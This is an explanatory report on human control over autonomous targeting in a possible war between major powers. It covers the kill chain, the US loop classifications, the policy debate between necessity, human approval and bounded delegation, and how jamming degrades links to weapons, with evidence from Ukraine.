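# Human control and autonomous targeting in a war between major powers

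## How targets are chosen and who decides to fire

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow jobs like shooting down missiles headed for a ship or homing on enemy radars. Small computers and image-recognition software now let a cheap drone select and engage targets too. Militaries preparing for a war between major powers, such as the United States and China or NATO and Russia, therefore have to settle how much of the decision to fire they will hand to machines, and when.

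Delegation here means a commander's decision to let a weapon or a subordinate make engagement decisions within set limits. An engagement is a single attack on a single target or tight group of targets. Public debate about "killer robots" often leaves out how an attack works and how many people already take part in it, so this section begins with the sequence of steps.

### One attack, step by step

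The US Air Force breaks an attack into six steps, informally called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The names of the steps grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), "engage" and "assess" came later.

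Suppose a surveillance drone picks up a mobile missile launcher that nobody had planned for. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, staff would handle it roughly as follows. Commanders have already decided which kinds of target matter most and where the sensors should look, so a person has chosen the class of target before the launcher appears. In the find step, a sensor detects something that meets the commanders' criteria. In the fix step, staff point more sensors at it to confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to hit. The Air Force calls this confirmation positive identification and treats it as crucial to having a valid target. In the track step, sensors keep the launcher in view. If they lose it, staff may have to repeat the fix step, or even the find step.

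The target step can take the longest. Staff at the air operations centre check the launcher against the rules of engagement, the law of war and a list of off-limits sites. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians, choose a suitable weapon and obtain approval to attack. In the engage step, someone confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it before releasing the weapon. If the weapon has a working data link, the operator may still be able to abort before impact. In the assess step, staff use sensors to check the result and may recommend a second attack.

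A person therefore has up to four chances to decide: on the class of target, the individual target, release and abort. Different people may make these decisions, on different days. The launcher falls under what the U.S. Air Force calls dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan. In deliberate targeting, planners work 72 to 96 hours ahead on an order that normally covers 24 hours of operations. Once the joint force commander has approved the planned missions, the crews who carry them out receive the authority to engage. For a dynamic target, a crew may need clearance from a controller (on a radar aircraft, for example), or it may receive the authority itself, with criteria to check before release. For certain sensitive targets, the authority may rest above the joint force commander. Allies also differ over when a target must be identified. In a reservation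 to NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2022), Italy maintains that only dynamic targeting requires positive identification during the mission.

People thus routinely delegate to one another within limits. With an autonomous weapon, people still choose the class of target, the area and the time, and they launch the weapon. But they no longer approve each individual target, and they may also lose the chance to abort.

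### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of decisions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, sets out the United States' own classes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the two sets of terms roughly as follows.

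| Loop term | What the person does | Class in the US directive |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves the particular engagement before the weapon fires | Semi-autonomous: the weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected |
| Human on the loop | Watches a weapon that fires by itself, and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | Cannot intervene in time | Autonomous, without supervision |

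The match is imperfect. Under the directive, operator-supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, so an "autonomous" weapon may still have a person watching it. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) also points out that the loop terms are not legal categories that states have agreed on. Still, there is more agreement on the core idea than the variety of terms suggests. Like the directive, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention.

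The Department of Defense uses "specific target group" to mean a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, and not a general class of target or a model of tank. Under this definition, an operator who sends a weapon against a particular column of tanks has selected the target, but one who sends it against any tank of a given type in a valley has left the selection to the weapon.

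### Testing the classes on real weapons

A homing torpedo can search for a ship with its own sonar after launch, when the crew may no longer be steering it. The Department of Defense still classes munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes the selected target, as far as possible, the only one the seeker will encounter. If a crew fires the same torpedo into waters where any of several ships might pass, with no particular one in mind, no human has selected the target.

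A sensor-triggered naval mine would be a very old kind of autonomous weapon under the plain words of the definition, because nobody picks the particular ship that sets it off. But the directive excludes mines from its scope.

A ship's close-in gun in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon because it fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches and can switch it off. American policy exempts such guns from extra review by senior officials if they defend against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment rather than people.

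The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emitters and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The reasoning above supports that, because "enemy radars" is a class of targets. If planners knew of one radar and confined the Harpy's search to that site, it would look more like the torpedo.

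A drone that locks on to a target its pilot chose is the easiest to classify. The directive expressly allows semi-autonomous weapons to use terminal guidance, the onboard software that steers a weapon through the last stretch. The operator of an early American Switchblade 600 flew the drone until the final dive, and the drone could keep pursuing the selected target after losing its data link. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, were closer to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but Just Security reports that the drones could continue without a radio signal and could identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision.

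Nearly all these answers depend on who selected the target, and the weapon's sophistication hardly matters. The Congressional Research Service makes the same point about the American definitions in general.

A weapon's class can therefore change when the procedure for using it changes. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", because the drone can run the whole mission while a person supervises. Yet in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision when an Altius identifies a possible target. Just Security concludes that the military is using both design and standing procedure to run what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

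The classification can also become less clear as time passes. In an example from the same article, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the group the commander selected no longer exists in its original form. The directive leaves open whether the swarm may now search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the old formation.

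Outsiders often cannot tell which class a weapon belongs to. A 2021 UN report described forces in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts interpreted this as full autonomy, which the manufacturer disputes. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can find and attack targets without an operator, but this account comes from Russia's opponent in the war.

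The most recent case is a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Outlook India, summarising an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that operators sent the drone to the station and that software then chose the object to hit, probably propane tanks. If the operators meant to hit the station itself, they selected the target and the software chose only where to strike it, but if they sent the drone to attack whatever it recognised there, the software selected the target. Investigators recovered a small Nvidia computer and what appeared to be visual-recognition software. Such evidence can show what a drone was capable of, but it reveals little about the orders its operators gave.

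### Law, policy, doctrine and rules of engagement

Four kinds of text govern how targets are chosen and who decides to fire, and news reports often confuse them. One is law, which binds a state from outside. The law of war requires attackers, whatever weapon they use, to distinguish military targets from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. Governments are still negotiating whether autonomous weapons need their own treaty.

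The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, not manual control of the weapon. Because the directive is policy, the government can rewrite it far more easily than a treaty. In 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still listed the 2023 text in August 2026 (the Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025).

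Doctrine is a military's official written account of how it intends to fight, and the basis for its training and plans. It guides commanders but does not by itself authorise any weapon or attack. The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not release it, so the latest public edition is still that of the Department of Defense (2018). A Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says the revised text treats the human in the loop as current practice but allows that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is compatible with the revised text, because the official was describing present practice and the quoted passage concerns a possible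 future. The directive allows both.

Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons in a given operation. They can be much stricter than the law. No-strike lists can also go beyond the law. According to another of the reservations that NATO records, a site may be listed for policy reasons, so attacking it would not always be illegal. Similarly, a weapon can be lawful, cleared under policy and included in doctrine while the rules of engagement still require a person to approve every shot. A commander with the right authority can loosen such an order quickly. If the weapon already has an automatic mode, moving the person from in the loop to on the loop may require no new purchase or public announcement.

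### What a war between major powers would change

Western militaries developed much of their current practice in campaigns against enemies who could do little to disrupt their radio links or main air bases. An American general quoted in U.S. Air Force doctrine says that, in the 2011 air campaign over Libya, a targeting centre outside the theatre developed about three-quarters of her command's targets and did about 90 per cent of its calculations of which weapon to use. That arrangement depends on long-distance communications, which a major power would attack through electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to detect, jam or deceive an enemy's communications, navigation and sensors. The Air Force expects adversaries to keep some ability to do this and wants its people trained to continue operating when they lose contact with higher headquarters.

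Major powers could also fire more weapons at once. They own enough missiles and drones to launch large salvos, which leave defenders little time for each incoming weapon. The enemy could strike air bases, ports and command centres, including the centres whose staff carry out the target step. Losses would be heavy. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) cites an estimate that drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine. A military that expects to lose many weapons will want large numbers of cheap ones, and it may struggle to give each its own operator.

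Early autonomy means that, before hostilities begin, a military authorises machines to make engagement decisions or makes that delegation unavoidable. Peacetime preparation is under way. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which will build and provide autonomous systems across the American forces. Supplying these weapons does not permit them to select their own targets, and it is disputed whether that permission will come before a war starts or only once fighting has begun. It is also disputed how much human oversight still adds when all of it has to come before launch, since nobody can approve a target or call off an attack once jamming has cut the link.

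## Three positions on when machines should be allowed to engage

The campaign against machines that choose their own targets grew quickly after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012. *Out of the Loop*, a reply by the law-of-war specialists Schmitt and Thurnher, called the report a scathing critique and credited it with starting a debate over whether taking humans out of the loop is lawful. Lawyers still argue about that, and officers, officials and analysts who expect a war between major powers now also argue about which division of control between humans and machines would win or lose it.

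Views on when machines should be allowed to engage fall into roughly three camps. The first holds that delegating engagements to machines is a military necessity and has to begin in peacetime. The second wants a person to approve each attack on people, or on targets whose identity is in doubt. The third would let machines choose targets within limits that people set before launch.

### Necessity

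1. Jamming and attacks on communications will cut operators off from many of their weapons.
2. Attacks will arrive faster than people can approve a response to each.
3. Rivals will let their machines decide, and a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not.
4. A force cannot learn to fight with autonomous weapons after the war has begun.

Therefore, commanders should have authority to delegate engagement decisions to machines, and their units should practise doing so, before hostilities begin.

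Each premise has its own defenders, and few people argue for all four. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, addresses the premise that communication links will fail. It calls fully autonomous weapons "necessary" to American support for Taiwan's defence, specifically weapons that are cheap enough to lose and can complete a mission where communication is impossible. A 2024 opinion piece in Breaking Defense says that engineers can make weapons harder to jam, but that there will still be "times when the jammers win". It concludes that the military will eventually need machines that decide what to destroy and whom to kill, even in ambiguous conditions.

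Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, made the claim about speed most bluntly: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." According to War Room (2024), the Army War College's online journal, he added that people could still supervise the AI, a role known as being on the loop, but would lose if they tried to intervene.

Other American officials have said similar things in milder terms, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) collects several of their statements. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led the command that defends North America, told senators in 2020 that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". But in February 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, said of having a human in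 the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible anymore." Sam Tangredi, a retired Navy captain who teaches at the Naval War College, believes that unmanned systems will need to make lethal decisions without direct human input in wartime, according to Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert*.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, and Isaac Flanagan come closest to defending the whole argument. In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, they describe electronic warfare severing links in Ukraine and machines acting faster than any human can. They write that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose", and that the first militaries to change how they think about command will win. According to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026), a summary of a later article by the two, less than 2 per cent of the $54.6 billion the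 Pentagon wants for autonomous warfare would go to doctrine and integration. Petraeus and Flanagan want Congress to reserve at least 5 per cent for doctrine, training and force design.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes furthest. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he writes that in conflicts beyond 2030 any military that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose. He adds that officers will have to master their profession beforehand because the decisive battles will end before anyone can learn from them. His argument depends on a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every cognitive task) will arrive by 2035 at the latest, though he thinks AI specialised for war would be enough if general intelligence never came. Petraeus and Flanagan base their argument on what drones already do in Ukraine, so it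 doesn't depend on Lacey's forecast.

Some supporters add a moral claim, summarised in The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, that governments have an obligation to use technology if it can take soldiers out of danger. In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023), Thomas Hammes argued that the United States must field autonomous weapons to succeed in battle, and opposed what he called an "anti-autonomy coalition".

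The four premises support different amounts of autonomy. If communication links fail but there is plenty of time to decide, a weapon could wait for human approval whenever it had contact and select targets itself only when it had none. If time is short but the links hold, supervised automatic defences might be enough. The premise about rivals adds little by itself, because a rival gains an advantage by delegating decisions to machines only if requiring human approval makes a force less effective.

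The premise about learning supports practising with autonomous weapons more directly than it supports letting them fire without approval. A unit can rehearse with them on a range while its rules of engagement still require approval for every shot. Petraeus and Flanagan ask Congress for money, feedback from operations and regular reporting, none of which would authorise a machine to fire. The case for early autonomy also depends on the claim that a force which has never held that authority in peacetime will get it too late.

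### Human approval for each attack

1. Machines misjudge context, especially in conditions unlike their training data or against an enemy who sets out to fool them.
2. Someone must weigh each use of lethal force and answer for it, and a machine can do neither.
3. Weapons that react to one another at machine speed can start or widen a war that nobody chose.
4. A person with enough time and information can catch some of these errors before the weapon fires.

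Therefore, a person should approve each attack on people or on targets whose identity is in doubt.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is the best-known opponent of autonomous weapons. Heller (2023) says it was founded in 2013 and is supported by more than 200 civil society organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a smaller group of experts, issued a statement in 2014 on what control of an attack would require. According to the statement, as quoted by DiNapoli, the commander must have full awareness of the target area, take an active part in the attack, have time to deliberate on the nature of the target, and have a means of suspending the attack quickly. Read literally, the last condition would exclude any weapon that its crew cannot recall.

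The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) often appears in this camp, but its view is less strict. In 2017 it listed these elements of control: predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, enough information for the operator, and restrictions on things such as target type, time and movement. It did not list approval of each attack. But it doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when the weapon selects and attacks a target.

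Some serving officers also want a person to decide. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, writes from within the Australian Defence Force and asks who would take the blame and bear the consequences if an autonomous commander got something wrong. He imagines two F-35A fighters that lose most contact with headquarters on their way to strike a hardened facility. Their missiles refine their own approach and aim point, but the pilots decide whether to proceed, abort or switch to another task. The pilots can do this because jamming cuts them off from headquarters but not from the missiles on their own aircraft. A drone launched from a ship hundreds of kilometres away has nobody on board to make that decision if jamming cuts its link to the ship.

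Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army information operations officer, focuses on what happens before anyone releases a weapon. In Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), he describes targeting as a command process in which software may sort and rank but a commander accepts the risk. He wants doctrine to put human judgment above a machine's recommendations, because reviewers who see a confident output may check the model's logic and stop challenging it. Some AI researchers would go further and have states agree to a prohibition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommended banning the use of autonomous weapons independently of humans.

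In an April 2026 paper addressed to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reaches a similar conclusion on grounds of military effectiveness. The group agrees with the necessity camp that autonomy lets a weapon keep operating after losing its communications link, and calls this the strongest operational case for removing people from the immediate loop. But it argues that speed, high volume and lost communications also make errors most dangerous, because nobody is there to stop them.

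The group's case depends on how machine-learning models differ from older software. Programmers wrote explicit rules for air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot, so engineers could trace why an input produced a particular output. A machine-learning model instead learns its rules from examples. A model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly on images of Russia or Germany, and its confidence scores may be just as high when it is wrong. An enemy can cause errors by corrupting the training data or altering objects on the ground. In one demonstration the group cites, strips of tape on a stop sign caused an image-recognition system to read it as a speed limit sign.

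Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. It says that people cannot build even minimal awareness of a situation in less than about three seconds, and that extra time helps little after about seven. It calls five seconds a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it. Its sources for the threshold include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task only loosely resembles a weapons operator's. The threshold is also hard to reconcile with the group's statement that, in accidents with the Patriot air-defence system, having ten seconds or less made the choice between automatic and manual modes meaningless.

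Under the proposal, commanders could waive the rule for mission necessity if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. A commander who expected heavy jamming could presumably use the waiver to send out a fully autonomous weapon. The law would be much weaker than a ban on such weapons, because it would only make human approval the default and require someone to justify each exception.

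### Bounded delegation

1. People already control force partly by setting limits in advance, and many ordinary weapons allow no continuous oversight once they are on their way.
2. A person who understands the weapon, and who chooses the class of target, the area and the duration, has exercised judgment over the attack.
3. Designers and testers can establish whether the weapon will keep within those limits.
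4. The people who designed, authorised and launched the weapon remain responsible for what it does.

Therefore, a machine may select and engage targets within the limits without approval for each one.

The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves room for this position. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz gave an early version in 2015 at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They considered control meaningful if operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully, and are properly trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control.

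DiNapoli, a serving US Army lawyer, compares Scharre and Horowitz's definition with those of the ICRC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and Article 36, another campaigning organisation. Unlike Scharre and Horowitz's, the other three require some ability to intervene. In a war with heavy jamming, this difference matters more than any other in the wording, because a weapon that has lost its link does not meet this requirement unless someone can reach it another way.

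Scharre is hard to assign to one position. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes him as writing in 2016 that people could, for many applications, keep authorising targets "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay". He also wrote that the degree of risk in fully autonomous weapons is qualitatively different from that in semi-autonomous ones. Someone can accept bounded delegation in principle and still prefer human approval wherever communications and time allow it.

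An essay in War on the Rocks proposes no longer describing humans as in, on or out of the loop, arguing that these terms falsely imply continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. It would instead emphasise the judgment of those who authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon. The essay also calls autonomous weapons increasingly critical for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

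DiNapoli offers the fullest defence. He calls human control of a system meaningful if a person keeps the ability to "understand and shape its outcomes". People can do this as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less involvement in one of these roles requires more in another. He gives the example of a father walking with his own child and a neighbour's. The father trusts his own child to stop at the road because he has spent years teaching her, but he keeps a hand ready for the other child. Similarly, thorough design and testing can justify less human control while a system is in use.

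He also uses an example to answer the worry about responsibility. A commander orders a drone to attack a man of 30 to 40 in a blue hat within a small map square, and the drone kills a civilian. If the square held many such men, or the intended target wore no hat, the blame lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the blame may lie with the people who built and tested the drone. Someone is answerable either way, but the example would not reassure people who want individual approval, because they think a description of a hat is a poor basis for killing anyone, whoever takes the blame.

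Under DiNapoli's rule, a weapon meant for jammed areas would need heavier testing and tighter limits than one that somebody can watch, though he does not dwell on this. His model supervisor watches the results from a drone swarm and corrects the swarm if some drones stray from her intent, which requires a working link. Once she loses that link, control depends entirely on the weapon's design, its testing and the launch order.

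The standard also sets no numerical limit on the size of the search area or the length of the search. DiNapoli considers this a strength and compares the standard to the "reasonable person" of negligence law, whose meaning courts worked out over many cases. But a military in the first week of a major war might have no cases to draw on.

### One attack under each position

Suppose a commander sends 40 drones against mobile missile launchers in a valley, and jamming cuts the link before they arrive. Someone who insists on human approval would let the drones strike only launchers that a person had already approved, and would have drones without an approved target turn back or ditch. Under bounded delegation, the drones could attack anything in the valley that matched the description of a launcher, but only until a set time. A believer in necessity would allow that too, and would say the unit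 should have had this authority and rehearsed the attack before the war.

Necessity and bounded delegation conflict when nobody can set tight limits, for instance because the launchers have mixed with civilian lorries. Bounded delegation then counts against launching an attack at all, whereas the Breaking Defense piece calls for machines that can decide in such ambiguous conditions. DiNapoli rejects the idea that human control must give way whenever keeping it would mean losing a strategic advantage, since the same reasoning could justify abandoning any restraint in war.

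### Where the positions agree

Automatic defence against incoming missiles is widely accepted. Americans for Responsible Innovation exempts it from the five-second rule, and Lacey wants defences that can act without human authorisation. DiNapoli cites an American gun system that shoots down incoming fire as an example of meaningful control. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with autonomous or semi-autonomous defensive systems.

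The limits of the agreement are unclear because defence and attack can be hard to separate in practice. In the opening seconds of Lacey's imagined war, the same network of AI agents that protects friendly computer systems launches massive attacks on the enemy's. He still insists that humans must keep the decision to start a war, and cites the false alarms that nearly led to nuclear war.

Supporters of necessity also accept limits. Petraeus and Flanagan want commanders to program in geographic boundaries, time limits, target criteria and conditions for aborting, and to plan for the loss of communications, according to *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype*, a report on their essay by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. Their position amounts to bounded delegation, because they hold that machines must decide but people must set the terms. Lacey wants limits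 too, set out in a statement of the commander's intent that could run to tens of thousands of pages. But his would govern every decision for the length of the war, whereas bounded delegation depends on limits narrow enough for a person to foresee what the weapon will meet.

People on both sides also think peacetime choices will be hard to reverse. Petraeus and Flanagan conclude that the United States should hurry. Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that Congress should legislate first, because weapons programmes gain political supporters and doctrine adapts to the equipment a force already has.

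### The questions that divide them

1. Do links fail badly enough? If operators can keep or restore contact most of the time, they can go on approving targets, and autonomy becomes a backup for unusual missions. If jamming is heavy and lasting, insisting on approval means giving up many attacks.

2. Is human approval too slow? The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* describes a human review step as potentially both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage. The answer may differ between shooting down a missile, where seconds count, and hunting a ship that will still be nearby in ten minutes.

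3. What do people catch? The case for approval assumes that operators stop a useful number of bad attacks. *Human vs Machine* raises the possibility that the safeguard survives in name while targets outnumber what any operator can review. If so, removing the operator would cost less than it seems, but a machine's errors would also go through unchecked under either arrangement.

4. What control survives a lost link? Bounded delegation depends on this, because nobody can correct the limits if the targets have scattered by the time the weapon arrives.

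5. Do institutions commit early? A military that buys autonomous weapons and trains with them may find it hard to go on withholding permission to use them. In Defense Priorities' *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (2026), Jennifer Kavanagh of that think tank calls automation "a slippery slope" because the appeal of taking humans out of the loop is so high.

6. Does fear drive delegation? A government that expects to lose its missiles or command posts in the first hours may give machines authority in advance. That could weaken crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Petraeus and Flanagan themselves warn that autonomous systems on two sides could answer each other within minutes and produce an escalation that no commander authorised.

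7. Can rules hold? Governments are discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the AI company Anthropic has fought the Pentagon over limits in a contract. Any agreement would be hard to check. As Fujimoto and Benz point out, nuclear inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, and nobody has a comparable test for what an AI system will do. Rules may also cover the wrong thing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from another Washington think tank, argues that the software commanding a group of weapons can itself select and engage targets, and wants the Pentagon's directive to cover it as well as the weapons.

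## How jamming cuts the link to a weapon, and what can replace it

The case for letting machines choose targets starts from the claim that jamming will cut operators off from their weapons. Jamming means transmitting radio energy on an enemy's frequencies so that its receivers can't pick out the signals they need. A remotely flown weapon may depend on radio signals for its control link, video link and satellite navigation.

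### What each lost signal takes away

The control link carries the operator's commands to the weapon. If it fails, a drone pilot may still see clear video from the drone's camera, but can't steer, approve an attack or call one off.

The video link carries the drone's picture back to the pilot. A pilot who loses it can still send commands but no longer knows what the drone's camera shows, so any order to attack would be a guess. To make an informed decision about a particular target, a person therefore needs both the video link and the command link to work at that moment.

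A weapon can use satellite navigation to find its position. As the Kyiv Post explains, an enemy can drown out the satellite signals or imitate them with false ones, which is called spoofing. A pilot with working video can often navigate by landmarks instead, but a shell fired at map coordinates has no pilot, so it drifts off course and misses. The miss may kill the wrong people, but a person still chose the target, and the remedy is better navigation.

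The timing of jamming matters as much as the type of signal jammed. If the control link fails after the pilot has picked out a tank and told the drone to lock on to it, the pilot can no longer correct or abort the attack. If the link fails ten minutes earlier, before anyone has seen the tank, the pilot cannot decide whether to attack it.

### Why a nearby jammer beats a distant operator

Radio energy spreads out as it travels. At twice the distance it covers four times the area, so a receiver picks up a quarter as much, and at ten times the distance it picks up a hundredth. This is the inverse-square rule. For a drone that can hear both its operator and a jammer, it gives:

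jammer's advantage = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

If an operator 10 km from a drone and a jammer 1 km from it transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong at the drone's receiver. The operator would need 100 times the power to match it, and a stronger transmitter is easier for the enemy to find and shell. This calculation assumes a clear line of sight and similar antennas. Hills and buildings usually weaken the operator's signal more than the jammer's, because the operator is further away.

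A jammer gains an advantage over the pilot as the drone flies towards it. In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, put Russia's major jamming systems about 7 km behind the front, with roughly one for every 10 km of front line, according to The Week (2023). If a Ukrainian pilot 5 km behind the other side of the front flies a drone straight towards a jammer of equal power, the pilot's signal at the drone is about twice as strong as the jammer's when the drone crosses the front. Five kilometres further on, the jammer's signal is 25 times as strong as the pilot's. Flights of this length were typical then. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drones on the Front Line for Ukraine’s Counteroffensive*, Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian drones, said ranges needed to grow from 5–12 km to 20–25 km.

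Russian troops also use portable jammers that protect a valuable vehicle or position within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar. A jammer 250 metres from the drone can match the strength of the signal the drone receives from an operator 10 km away with only 1/1,600 of the operator's transmitting power.

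The video link's receiver, by contrast, is at the operator's end. A jammer beside the target is about as far from that receiver as the drone is, so the jammer has no advantage in distance, though it may well have more power than a small drone's transmitter. Satellite navigation is the easiest of the three to overpower. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so a jammer 20 km from a shell is a thousand times closer, and at equal power its signal is a million times as strong when it reaches the shell.

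### What the figures from Ukraine measure

The best-known estimate of drone losses is RUSI's, from May 2023, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. According to UAS Vision, the figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers interviewed in April and May. RUSI's Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds wrote only that Russian interference with navigation was "contributing" to the losses, as quoted in The EurAsian Times' *Russia ‘Smashing’ 330 Ukrainian UAVs Per Day*. The total would also include drones that Russian troops shot down, though people often quote it as the number lost to jamming.

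That August, a Ukrainian official put losses much lower, at 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, or at most about 1,350 a month. RUSI's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023), a reposted Business Insider article, leaves open whether RUSI overstated the losses or Ukrainian officials played them down. The two figures may also cover different drones. Both figures predate most of the growth in Ukraine's drone production, and neither shows what share of the losses jamming caused.

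The evidence is better for Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers by GPS. According to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal republished in May 2024, a confidential Ukrainian assessment found that more than half of these shells hit their targets in early 2023 and fewer than 10 per cent did so several months later. The assessors relied on direct visual observation. They warned that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many impacts went unobserved, so the final rate is uncertain.

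The New York Times reported that the shells' success rate fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August, based on a study of nearly 3,000 shells, according to the Kyiv Post. The cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. The New York Times reporters saw one of two confidential Ukrainian reports and had the other described to them, according to the version in The Japan Times (2024). Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress that the rate fell faster, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes him.

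These accounts all describe a collapse in accuracy but differ on how fast it happened. The Kyiv Post also doubts that jamming explains the whole decline. Crews may have entered poor coordinates or skipped some of the laborious programming, and the published accounts don't specify how close a shell had to land to count as a hit. Some guided shells that don't use GPS also became less accurate, for reasons nobody has explained. Still, two Ukrainian artillery commanders said the army had stopped using Excalibur, which suggests the decline was large enough to matter to its crews.

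Other weapons did better against Russian jamming. The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, was introduced in February 2023 and within weeks began missing by distances from 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The manufacturer sent an improved version in May, but Russia adapted again, and hit rates reached a low in July. Even so, the Ukrainian assessment put the JDAM's hit rate above 60 per cent for much of the year, and the hit rate of the GBU-39, another American bomb, at nearly 90 per cent.

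In 2026 the advantage shifted away from jamming. *Russian KABs have become more accurate*, published by UA.News, reports that the Ukrainian outlet Texty used satellite images to compare where Russian glide bombs fell in two sectors. Near Selidovo in 2025, the bombs hit the tree lines where troops shelter 1.3 times as often as chance would predict. Near Mala Tokmachka in 2026, the figure was between nearly 2 and about 3.5 times. Texty credits new antennas with up to 16 elements, which help a receiver separate satellite signals from jamming. That is plausible, but the comparison covers different places as well as different years, and Russian crews may have aimed at tree lines more often.

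No one steers an Excalibur or approves its target in flight, so its failures have no bearing on whether a machine should select targets, although people who argue for autonomous weapons sometimes cite the Excalibur figures.

Terminal guidance is more relevant, because it takes over when a pilot may lose the link. Most of the evidence concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies using the drone's own camera. Bondar reports that onboard guidance in the final approach raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but no one ran a controlled trial, and some of the companies sell the equipment.

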